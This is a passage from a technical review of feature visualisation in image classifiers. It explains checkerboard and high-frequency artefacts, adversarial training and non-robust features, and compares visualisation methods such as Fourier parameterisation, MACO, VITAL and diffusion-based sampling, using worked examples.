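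"Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" reports that the checkerboard pattern disappeared when the deconvolutions in a generator were replaced with a plain enlargement of the image followed by an ordinary convolution. With deconvolutions, the pattern was already there when the weights were still random, so it does not depend on learning.

The second comparison is closer to feature visualisation because it involves a gradient that reaches the pixels. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient back to the pixels. The generated images contained strong artefacts with a period of two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of two, but only very mild artefacts when it had a stride of one. Odena and colleagues say that this happens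 "in some cases", when the generator itself has no tendency to produce or suppress checkerboards. They show example images but give no measurements.

They also ran *DeepDream* with the image in the same position at every step, which produced severe artefacts, and with a different position at each step, which produced weaker ones. In the earlier example, a one-pixel shift turns the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 1, 2, and the two average to 1.5 everywhere.

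This comparison changes the loop, but it tests the design of the network. If a network has a stride of one, no pooling and edges that wrap around, shifting the image shifts all the responses with it, and their sum over all positions stays the same. Shifts between steps would then make no difference to the final image. Any improvement from shifting must therefore come from strides, pooling or the image borders.

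### The less regular pattern

Some of the fine texture in the fixed-position *DeepDream* image was a high-frequency pattern less organised than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues believe max pooling causes this pattern, but they did not test the idea by changing the pooling. They note that Hénaff and Simoncelli had linked max pooling to high-frequency artefacts in 2015.

The idea is plausible because max pooling passes the gradient back only to the maximum. Suppose a toy network pools pairs of pixels and adds up the results, and gradient ascent starts from the noise (0.3, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2), (0.4, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7). The gradient is 1 at the brighter pixel of each pair and 0 at the other. Each step widens the difference, so the same pixel stays brighter. If 1 is the highest value allowed, the ascent ends at (0.3, 1), (1, 0.2), (1, 0.1), (0.2, 1). This is an irregular row of light and dark pixels,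 and their arrangement comes entirely from the starting noise. Average pooling would give both pixels in each pair the same gradient and leave their difference unchanged.

A real network pools filter responses rather than pixels, and the position of the largest response can change as the image changes. But the example suggests that changing the starting noise could help tell the two kinds of texture apart. A checkerboard caused by a stride should stay in place, while a pattern caused by max pooling should change.

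### Blurring before discarding pixels

Strides also affect the forward pass, where they make some waves indistinguishable. For example, a ripple with a period of two pixels can look the same as uniform brightness. Engineers call this aliasing, and the standard remedy is to blur a signal before discarding part of it.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added this blur to existing classifiers. He split max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. Applied to the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, ordinary max pooling over pairs gives 0 1 0 1. After a shift of one pixel, it gives 1 1 1 1. With a blur between the two steps, the results are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer. For a strided convolution, Zhang computed the responses with a stride of one, applied the ReLU, blurred the result and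 then kept every second value.

He tried three blurs, with weights proportional to (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). On ImageNet, they raised the stability of ResNet50 by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Stability is how often the network gives the same answer for two shifted copies of a photograph. ResNet101, with twice as many layers, was only 0.6 points more stable than ResNet50. The blurs also raised ResNet50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

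The blurs should also remove the checkerboard from the gradient. With a stride of two, (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) gives even pixels a total weight of 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 and odd pixels 4 + 4 = 8, and the other two blurs also weight even and odd pixels equally. If the gradient from later layers is smooth, a blurred layer adds no checkerboard to it. The irregular texture from max pooling could remain, because the network still takes a maximum.

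Zhang tested classification and image generation but not feature visualisation, so this prediction needs its own experiment. His networks would not be ideal for it because, to save computation, he left the first strided convolution of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet-v2 unchanged, and that layer is the closest to the pixels. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) takes the blurring further. It proposes a pooling step that avoids both aliasing and spectral leakage, a distortion that can arise when a filter cuts frequencies off abruptly, and it aims to make networks harder to disturb with small changes to the image.

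The gain in accuracy suggests that a classifier does not need to be sensitive to aliased ripples. It is less clear whether an ordinary ResNet50 uses that sensitivity, because the blurred network was trained separately and may have learned to rely on other patterns.

### Training against small changes

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, to change a network's answer. The usual way to make one is the same loop as in feature visualisation, except that it starts from a photograph and keeps the total change below a limit ε. *Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns in images optimised without constraints as closely related to adversarial examples.

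Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss L(x, y) small, where x is a photograph, y its label and the loss a measure of error. Adversarial training replaces the loss for each photograph with

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

At every training step, the program searches for a harmful change to each photograph and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered photographs correctly.

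*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared ResNet50 networks with and without this training on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, a subset sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. Training used seven gradient steps to search for the harmful change, with ε = 3 and pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of this size alters each value by less than 0.01.

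| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack (ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |

They then maximised single units in the last layer before the class scores, using 200 steps and no regulariser. Their only constraint was to keep the image within a distance of 1,000 from its starting point. This had no effect, because no two 224 × 224 pixel images are more than 388 apart.

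For the ordinary network, the activation rose easily, but the images tended to look meaningless. Many still resembled the starting image, and others contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. The images from the adversarially trained network showed recognisable features, and one unit produced the same feature when starting from different photographs and from noise. Small random shifts and rotations improved the images for VGG16, a classifier with ordinary training, but they remained much harder to recognise than those from the adversarially trained network.

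*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast on Restricted ImageNet. Training with even one search step per photograph produced distinct patterns, slightly less complex than those from seven steps, while features from ordinary training looked like noise. In both studies the researchers judged the images by eye.

The two ResNet50 networks have the same strides and pooling, and the gradient ascent loop was the same for both. Uneven pixel coverage therefore cannot be enough on its own to fill an image with noise. It may still contribute, since adversarial training could adjust the weights to cancel its effects. The clearer images show a different network, with different weights and an ImageNet accuracy 18 points lower, so they are not a better view of the ordinary network.

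### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Perhaps ordinary networks respond to these fine patterns because the patterns help with classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst small change to every image.

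Suppose a faint pattern has strength +0.1 in every photograph of a cat and −0.1 in every photograph of a dog. A network could use it to separate the two perfectly. But subtracting 0.2 of the pattern from a cat photograph gives it the dog's value, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for relying on it.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For each photograph, they picked a target class at random, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A person would see a dog labelled "ship", for example. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

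In a second version, the target was always the next class in the list. If a network learned only what people can see in those images, it would label each test photograph with the next class and get nearly all of them wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

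The small changes must have contained information that also helps with real photographs. Gabriel Goh found that traces of visible features leak into the set with random targets and account for a small amount of accuracy. Such leakage cannot explain the second version, where the visible features lead to wrong answers.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained mainly robust features. For each original training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and changed it until an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images classified 85.4% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and 48.2% under an attack with ε = 0.25. A network trained in the same way on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 4.5%. Since the training method was the same, the sensitivity to small changes depended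 on the training images.

The researchers do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that a new network could not learn to classify from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. A fine pattern in an optimised image could be of either kind.

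Features that people can't see may still be related to ones they can. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small parts of meaningful patterns and look strange only in isolation, while others are artefacts of the dataset. If many are of the first kind, some of the speckle in an optimised image may be the fine detail of something like fur, without the coarse shapes that would make it recognisable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the account of Ilyas and colleagues, instead describes non-robust features as always noise-like and meaningless to people.

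### Sensitivity by frequency

The changes in these experiments are invisible because they are small, and they need not consist of high frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the frequencies directly in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Like Tsuzuku and Sato, they added single waves of equal norm to photographs and counted the mistakes, but they compared networks trained normally, adversarially, or on photographs with random pixel noise.

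On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. On ImageNet, noise training had a similar effect on ResNet50. Accuracy under common kinds of image damage shows the same trade-off. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five levels of damage. Shot noise, a kind of random grain, contains relatively more high frequencies than photographs do, while fog mainly affects low frequencies.

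| Training | Clean photographs | Shot noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| With random noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 72.6% |

The spectrum of adversarial changes was spread about evenly over all frequencies for the ordinary network. For the adversarially trained network, the changes were mostly low-frequency, as natural images are.

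An image made of equal amounts of every wave that fits on a pixel grid looks like fine noise, because most of those waves have high frequencies. Only a quarter of them have a frequency below 0.25 cycles per pixel both across and down the image, and only 1% are below 0.05 in both directions. An optimised image can therefore be full of speckle even if the unit has no special preference for high frequencies.

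Yin and colleagues suggest that this may explain the recognisable images from adversarially trained networks. *Feature Visualization* had obtained clearer images by making the optimisation favour low frequencies, and adversarial training may shift the gradient in the same direction. If so, networks trained with random noise instead should also give clearer optimised images. But frequency does not explain everything, since training a network on noise with the same spectrum as fog reduced its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%.

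They also showed that fine detail contains enough information for classification. When they trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to their high frequencies, accuracy was above 50%, although people could barely see anything in the images. These networks had only high frequencies to learn from. A network trained on ordinary photographs also has the low frequencies and may use fine detail less.

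*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes this literature as empirical and proposes a more rigorous measure of sensitivity. Its summary of earlier findings agrees with the results above.

### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and uses one shared set of weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers. Its main layers then combine information from different patches using a mechanism called attention instead of sliding filters. Attention can reach across the whole image even in the lowest layers.

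Cutting an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels amounts to a convolution with filters 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16. Every pixel lies in exactly one window, so coverage is even, though the weights still differ within the window. If the objective sums one filter's output over all patches, the gradient contains a copy of that filter in every patch. The learned filters resemble building blocks for the fine structure within a patch, so these copies can contain fine texture too. The resulting pattern should therefore repeat every 16 pixels, possibly with breaks at the patch borders.

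Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, made optimised images for three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides its input into 16×16-pixel patches. In the transformer's first two layers they found periodic dots, lines and stripes, which they compare to pixel arrays and fabric. They think these patterns probably reflect fine texture and the alignment of the patch grid. But MobileNet, one of the convolutional networks, also produced grids and checkerboards in its middle layers, so a grid pattern alone does not show that a network is a transformer.

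Zhu and Cangelosi found a clearer difference when they made adversarial examples. The changes for ViT-B/16 formed a distinct grid or checkerboard, which was absent or less structured for ResNet50V2. They say this is "possibly" because the transformer works on patches and lacks the built-in assumptions of a convolution. The comparison was unequal, because each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 for the transformer but only 0.01 for ResNet50V2. They illustrate the result with three photographs. A better test would vary the patch size. If patches cause the grid, its period should double when the patch width increases from 16 to 32 pixels.

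Images made from transformers also tend to contain more fine texture than those made from older networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the method of *Feature Visualization* to a transformer, making ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in VGG or in LeNet, a much older network. They suggest that the method's preference for low frequencies stops working when a network is very deep. The method also fails on ResNet50V2, which is convolutional, so the transformer's patches cannot be the only reason. VGG has five max-pooling layers, so pooling does not always lead to excess fine texture once the loop favours low frequencies.

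*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) gives a more favourable picture of transformers. It applied feature visualisation to seven families, including ViT, DeiT and Swin, and found that their images consistently had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. It obtained informative images from the feedforward layers, which process each patch separately between the attention steps. A transformer's images thus depend on which part the researcher maximises, which makes general comparisons with convolutional networks difficult.

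### By-product or real sensitivity

Fine texture may be a by-product of strides, pooling and patches, with little relation to what a network detects in photographs, or it may reveal a sensitivity that the network uses. The gradient cannot show which explanation is correct, because it is exact and adding a little of the pattern raises the activation either way.

A stride of two makes a layer sensitive to a checkerboard pattern, whatever the network has learned to detect. For example, if the filter (1, 1, 1) has a stride of two, making the even pixels 0.1 brighter and the odd pixels 0.1 darker raises every response by 0.1. With a stride of one, the same change would raise half the responses by 0.1 and lower the other half by 0.1, so their sum would stay the same.

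The disagreement is about natural images. In a linear unit, each wave contributes the unit's sensitivity to that wave times the wave's strength in the image. Suppose a unit is twice as sensitive to a fine ripple as to a broad wave, but the broad wave is fifty times stronger in a photograph. The ripple then contributes only 4% as much as the broad wave. Gradient ascent can add any amount of the ripple, so the ripple dominates the optimised image. Both accounts are right about such a unit, because it is sensitive to the ripple but rarely receives it as input.

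The evidence favours the by-product account of the regular checkerboard, and none of it depends on what the network has learned. The checkerboard appears in generators with random weights, nearly disappears when the discriminator's stride changes from two to one, and weakens when the image moves relative to the grid.

The irregular texture depends much more on training. When Engstrom and colleagues changed ResNet50's training but kept its design, recognisable features replaced the noise. The design may make this texture possible, but standard training either produces it or fails to suppress it.

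Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the network also uses this sensitivity on photographs by training new networks on altered images. They repeated the test with five architectures, all trained on images altered for one ResNet50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet50's adversarial examples. If the changes had reflected only ResNet50's strides and pooling, training on them should have helped other architectures little on real photographs. Part of the sensitivity must therefore match patterns in the photographs themselves, although the result does not show how large that part is or which frequencies it involves.

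That experiment also tests whole classifiers, whereas a single channel in an early or middle layer may respond to fine patterns that don't affect the final answer, for instance because later layers cancel them. To test one channel, a researcher could take the photographs that activate it most, remove the frequencies that dominate its optimised image, and measure how far its activation falls. A large drop would mean that the channel relies on those frequencies in natural images. If the activation barely changed, the texture would be weak evidence of how the channel responds to photographs, even though it raises the activation in the optimised image.

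## Experiments that change the optimiser: the same filter under different constraints

Researchers can also keep the network's weights, strides and pooling the same and change only the optimisation loop. Any difference between two images of the same unit then comes from how the researcher made them.

### One gorilla, several settings

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, made this comparison for the "gorilla" output of a classifier nearly identical to AlexNet, a network from 2012. After each gradient step they applied a correction r to the image:

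x ← r(x + η∇a(x)).

Yosinski and colleagues tried four corrections. Decay multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ, which pulls the image towards a neutral average. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The other two set pixels to zero, either the faintest or those that contribute least to the activation. From 300 random combinations, they kept four that gave recognisable gorillas in different styles. Three of them appear below.

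| Decay θ | Blur | Pixels set to zero | The image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Width 1, every fourth step | None | Mostly low frequencies |
| 0.3 | None | Faintest 20% | High frequencies |
| 0 | Width 0.5, every fourth step | Faintest 50% | A few important regions |

Someone who saw only the first image would conclude that the gorilla unit responds to broad shapes, or to fine detail if they saw only the second. Yosinski and colleagues thought the first setting was the best single choice, but found that people often learn more from seeing all four.

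A short calculation shows why the first two rows differ. Suppose the gradient adds the same amount ηg to a wave at every step. With decay, the wave stops growing when its strength reaches ηg(1 − θ)/θ. This limit is the same multiple of g for every frequency, so decay lowers the contrast but keeps the mix of frequencies the gradient supplies.

Blurring changes the relative strengths of the waves in an image. A blur with weights (1, 2, 1)/4 along a row multiplies a wave of frequency f by b = (1 + cos 2πf)/2, and the wave stops growing when its amplitude reaches ηg·b/(1 − b). This limit is about 40ηg for a wave with a period of 20 pixels, ηg for a period of four, and zero for a period of two. With equal gradients, the wave of period 20 ends up about 40 times as strong as the wave of period four, so the blur may account for much of the strength of broad bands in a blurred image.

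Yosinski and colleagues also suggested that speckle appears partly because fine detail is weak in photographs and the network has learned to amplify it. In their first layer, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90 on photographs, while the five with the highest frequencies averaged 5.4. For a second-layer unit to use both kinds equally, its weights on the high-frequency filters must be about 17 times as large. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes fine detail more than coarse shapes. The researchers called this hypothesis tentative and did not test it by changing the weights.

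### Why penalties on fine detail also remove edges

Instead of correcting the image after each step, a researcher can subtract a penalty from the objective and maximise a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. In a common form,

R(x) = Σ |x[m+1, s] − x[m, s]| + |x[m, s+1] − x[m, s]|,

where m and s are the row and column. Some programs square the differences instead. The table gives both versions for four short rows of pixels.

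| Row | Sum of differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual ramp: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin line: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Finest stripes: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty is largest for the stripes, as intended. But it is twice as large for the line as for the edge, so the line will appear only if it raises the activation enough to make up for the penalty. With squared differences, the penalty is also five times as large for a sharp edge as for a ramp of the same height.

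Blurring has a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* describes it as an implicit penalty on each frequency, and notes that both methods discourage real edges along with noise. Neither method can separate edges from noise by frequency, because a sharp edge contains some of the same high frequencies as the noise. One pass of the (1, 2, 1)/4 blur turns the edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1.

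A blur can turn lines into waves. The row 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, for example, has a thin bright line every four pixels. If the row wraps around, one pass of the same blur gives 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25, which is a pure wave of period four on a grey background. The optimised image for a unit that detects thin parallel lines can therefore be full of smooth waves. According to *Feature Visualization*, a bilateral filter reduces the problem slightly. It averages mainly over neighbours of similar brightness, so it mixes the two sides of an edge less.

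### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Another approach requires the image to activate the filter even after small changes. At each step, the program picks a random transformation τ and follows the gradient of a(τ(x)), so over many steps it raises the average activation over all transformations.

*Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its images of InceptionV1, with the optimiser Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Each step applied the following transformations in order:

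1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Shifts weaken checkerboards by moving the image relative to the network's strides. Scaling and rotation also change the pattern itself, so stripes have to excite the unit even when their period is 5% longer or shorter, or their direction is 5 degrees off. This makes the optimiser less likely to produce stripes that work only at one exact angle.

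Scaling and rotation also act partly as a penalty on high frequencies, because they place pixels between the points of the original grid and the program has to interpolate their values. Halfway between two pixels, linear interpolation takes their average. For the finest stripes, 1, −1, 1, −1, that average is zero, while a wave with a period of 20 pixels keeps 99% of its strength. A speckle may therefore disappear under these transformations because interpolation averaged it away, and not because the filter's response to it was fragile.

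Robustness also lowers activation. Fel and colleagues measured this in 2023 on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that can work with patches of different sizes. Their Fourier-based images reached an average class score of 12.4 without random transformations and 3.22 with them. The transformations also made the images more like photographs, reducing the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 312.5 to 259.0. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images inside another network and is lower for more similar sets. The more natural-looking images are the weaker stimuli here, so these methods reduce activation to make the picture readable rather than simply finding a better maximum.

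### Optimising waves instead of pixels

In the 2017 recipe, the program adjusts Fourier coefficients rather than pixels. As Fel and colleagues write it,

x = F⁻¹(w · z),

where z holds one adjustable number for each wave, w is a fixed set of scale factors and F⁻¹ converts the result to pixels. The factors are larger for low frequencies, because these are stronger in photographs.

Suppose w = 1/f, which roughly matches how the strength of waves falls with frequency in photographs. Plain gradient ascent changes a coefficient z by ηwg, and so changes the wave in the image by ηw²g. For the same gradient g, a wave of 0.05 cycles per pixel then grows 100 times as fast as one of 0.5 cycles per pixel. Adam initially reduces this ratio to about ten, because it divides the gradient of each coefficient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so all coefficients change at about the same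 rate.

The recipe treats colour in a similar way. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measured these correlations in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the table of correlations C as LLᵀ, to obtain uncorrelated colour coordinates. A gradient step in the new coordinates changes the colours by ηCg instead of ηg. With two colour channels and a correlation of 0.9, a gradient that brightens both, (1, 1), becomes (1.9, 1.9). A gradient that raises one and lowers the other, (1, −1), becomes (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as hue, and garish colours develop slowly.

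If every w is above zero, the Fourier parameterisation can still produce any image, even one full of speckle, with some choice of z, and the maxima of a(x) stay where they were. Blurring the image, by contrast, removes fine detail at every step. *Feature Visualization* left open whether the Fourier parameterisation only speeds up the search or leads it to different maxima.

The article gives evidence for both. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that gradient ascent had not converged and was merely slow. However, the parameterisation still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns with all other regularisers turned off. For the single squared filter analysed earlier, the choice of parameterisation could affect only the speed, since gradient ascent reaches the filter's strongest wave from any random start. But a deep network has many local maxima,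 and rescaling the coordinates can change which one gradient ascent reaches from a given starting point.

The two explanations are hard to separate because researchers usually stop the optimisation early. If a fine texture would need a million steps to develop, it will be missing after 2,560 steps whether or not it belongs to the final maximum. Researchers could test this by running both versions from the same noise until they stop improving, then comparing the images and their activations.

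### Generator networks

A stronger constraint restricts the search to images that a second network can produce. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator G, a network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture. Gradient ascent changes z to maximise a(G(z)).

*Feature Visualization* describes learned priors of this kind as the most photorealistic option, but notes that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. A generator that has learned to draw only sharp, coherent objects will draw one even for a unit that responds only to a texture.

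Realism scores can't establish how faithful such images are, because a learned prior forces images to resemble photographs and almost guarantees a good score. Fel and colleagues left these methods out of their comparison for this reason.

### Fixed magnitudes: MACO

Fel and colleagues wanted natural-looking images without a generator. Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), splits each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude (the strength of the wave) and a phase (the position of its light bands). The program fixes the magnitudes M at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases φ:

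x = F⁻¹(M · e^(iφ)).

Phase strongly affects what people see. For example, flipping the wave of period two in the four-pixel row (1, 0, 0, 0), so that its light and dark bands change places, gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The picture is different, but each wave has the same magnitude as before.

The researchers made 500 images for each of three networks and compared MACO with the Fourier method and with direct optimisation of pixels. Each cell in the table gives the distance from photographs of the same class, measured inside the network, and the FID. Lower is better for both.

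| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1,866 / 247 | 1,920 / 269 | 1,933 / 346 |
| Fourier | 1,815 / 250 | 1,817 / 258 | 1,837 / 318 |
| MACO | 1,473 / 231 | 1,097 / 242 | 1,248 / 313 |

MACO did best throughout. Six other classifiers also recognised its images more often than the Fourier images, with accuracies of 48% to 97% against 20% to 64%. The pixel and Fourier images, which both went through the same ten transformations, had fairly similar scores, and on FlexiViT the pixel images had a slightly better FID. Once the loop includes enough transformations, optimising Fourier coefficients may add little on these networks.

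The prior in MACO fixes how much of each frequency an image contains, regardless of which frequencies the unit responds to most strongly. Because it leaves all the phases free, the prior is a mild constraint for recognising objects, but it determines what the images can show about waves and speckle. No MACO image can be a single grating or have more fine texture overall than an average photograph. The program can only concentrate stripes of a given frequency in one place and make them cancel elsewhere. For the squared and summed filter analysed earlier, every phase gives the same score, so MACO has no gradient to follow unless the random crops supply one.

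Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative, for example to reveal a spurious feature, and that such an image would score worse on their measures.

### Matching photographs inside the network: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the image until the network's internal responses to it are distributed similarly to its responses to 50 reference photographs. This objective replaces maximising the activation.

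For each channel, the program sorts the responses to each photograph and averages the sorted lists. Suppose the average list for four positions is 0, 0, 1, 6, and the current image gives responses of 3, 5, 4 and 6. The program matches them by rank, so the targets are 0, 1, 0 and 6, and the loss is the mean squared difference, (9 + 16 + 16 + 0)/4 = 10.25. Reducing the loss means keeping one strong response, at any position, and weakening the other three. A pattern that repeats from edge to edge therefore raises the loss, unless the photographs contain it too.

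Görgün and colleagues obtained the following results for the output units of ResNet50. They computed FID with ResNet50's own features, so their FID values cannot be compared with those in the MACO table. CLIP is a separate model that matches images to written descriptions.

| Images | ResNet50 names the class | FID | CLIP names the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
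| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an older method, also matches feature statistics but raises the class score directly. It had a better FID than VITAL, but CLIP recognised far fewer of its images. On ViT-L-32, a large transformer, CLIP recognised 56.0% of VITAL's images, 17.5% of MACO's and 10.3% of the Fourier images.

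ResNet50 recognised 29.4% of the MACO images made from it at 224 pixels, but only 2.1% at 1,024 pixels. Fel and colleagues, who used ResNet50V2 and 512 pixels, had found that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of MACO images. The networks and programs differ, so neither result shows how recognisable MACO images are in general.

VITAL's images depend heavily on the reference photographs. In the standard version for output units, the loss compares responses in earlier layers and does not include the output unit, so the class affects the image only through the choice of photographs. For units inside the network, VITAL selects the image patches that excite the unit most and weights each response by its relevance to the unit, as estimated by layer-wise relevance propagation.

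Görgün and colleagues also applied this weighting to output units. In the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and the colour of its spore print remained. Much of the original picture had shown features of mushroom photographs that the unit did not use to identify the mushrooms.

They also spoiled the reference set by adding photographs from other classes.

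| Photographs added from other classes | ResNet50 names the class | FID | CLIP names the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 73 | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 87 | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 113 | 47.3% |

The picture became steadily harder for CLIP to recognise, but ResNet50 classified it correctly almost every time. A high score from the network under study therefore does not show how much of an image comes from the reference photographs.

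### Sampling with a diffusion model: EnergyDPS

In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the search for one best image with random sampling. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which has learned from photographs to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program also nudges the image in the direction that raises the activation. It aims to draw images with probability

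q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose that 90% of natural images have an activation of 0 and 10% have an activation of 2. With β = 1, the second group makes up 45% of the samples, and with β = 2 it makes up 86%. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The program only approximates it, because the exact correction at each step is unknown.

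Zhou and colleagues applied EnergyDPS to DINOv3, a vision model, and studied features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For 100 random features, they tuned each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated it most. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, while a pixel-based method scored 0.42 and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts, scored 0.33. On NRQM, a second quality measure, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and the pixel-based method 4.49.

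Four people also rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their average scores ranged from 2.31 to 3.57 for EnergyDPS and from 1.02 to 2.77 for the pixel-based method. This baseline is labelled MACO but described as optimising pixels directly. The method of Fel and colleagues fixes the magnitudes, so the comparison provides little evidence about it.

To test how much the prior matters, Zhou and colleagues switched to a diffusion model trained only on photographs of faces. One measure of quality, QualiCLIP, fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but the other, NRQM, barely reflected the change, going from 6.78 to 6.74. The researchers accept that the images depend on the chosen prior, and that a prior of natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to. Waves and speckle are such patterns, so if a diffusion model gives them a low probability,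 their absence from a sample is weak evidence that the feature does not respond to them.

However, sampling can show patterns that a single maximum misses. For one feature, samples with low activation showed the green surface and lines of a tennis court, while those with high activation showed a tennis ball. Ordinary gradient ascent maximises activation, so it could easily miss the court.

### Making the images differ

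*Feature Visualization* had found a simpler way to get varied images in 2017. The program optimises several images of the same unit at once and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for being different. For each image, it first computes a Gram matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds at the same positions:

G[i, j] = Σ (response of filter i) × (response of filter j), summed over positions.

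The diversity term is then minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices:

C = −Σ (Ga · Gb) / (‖Ga‖ ‖Gb‖), over all pairs of different images a and b.

If two filters always respond together in one image, its matrix G might have the entries 1, 1, 1, 1. If they respond equally often but never together in another image, the entries might be 1, 0, 0, 1. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 2/(2 × √2), or 0.71. Moving an object to another place does not change G, so the images have to differ in texture or content.

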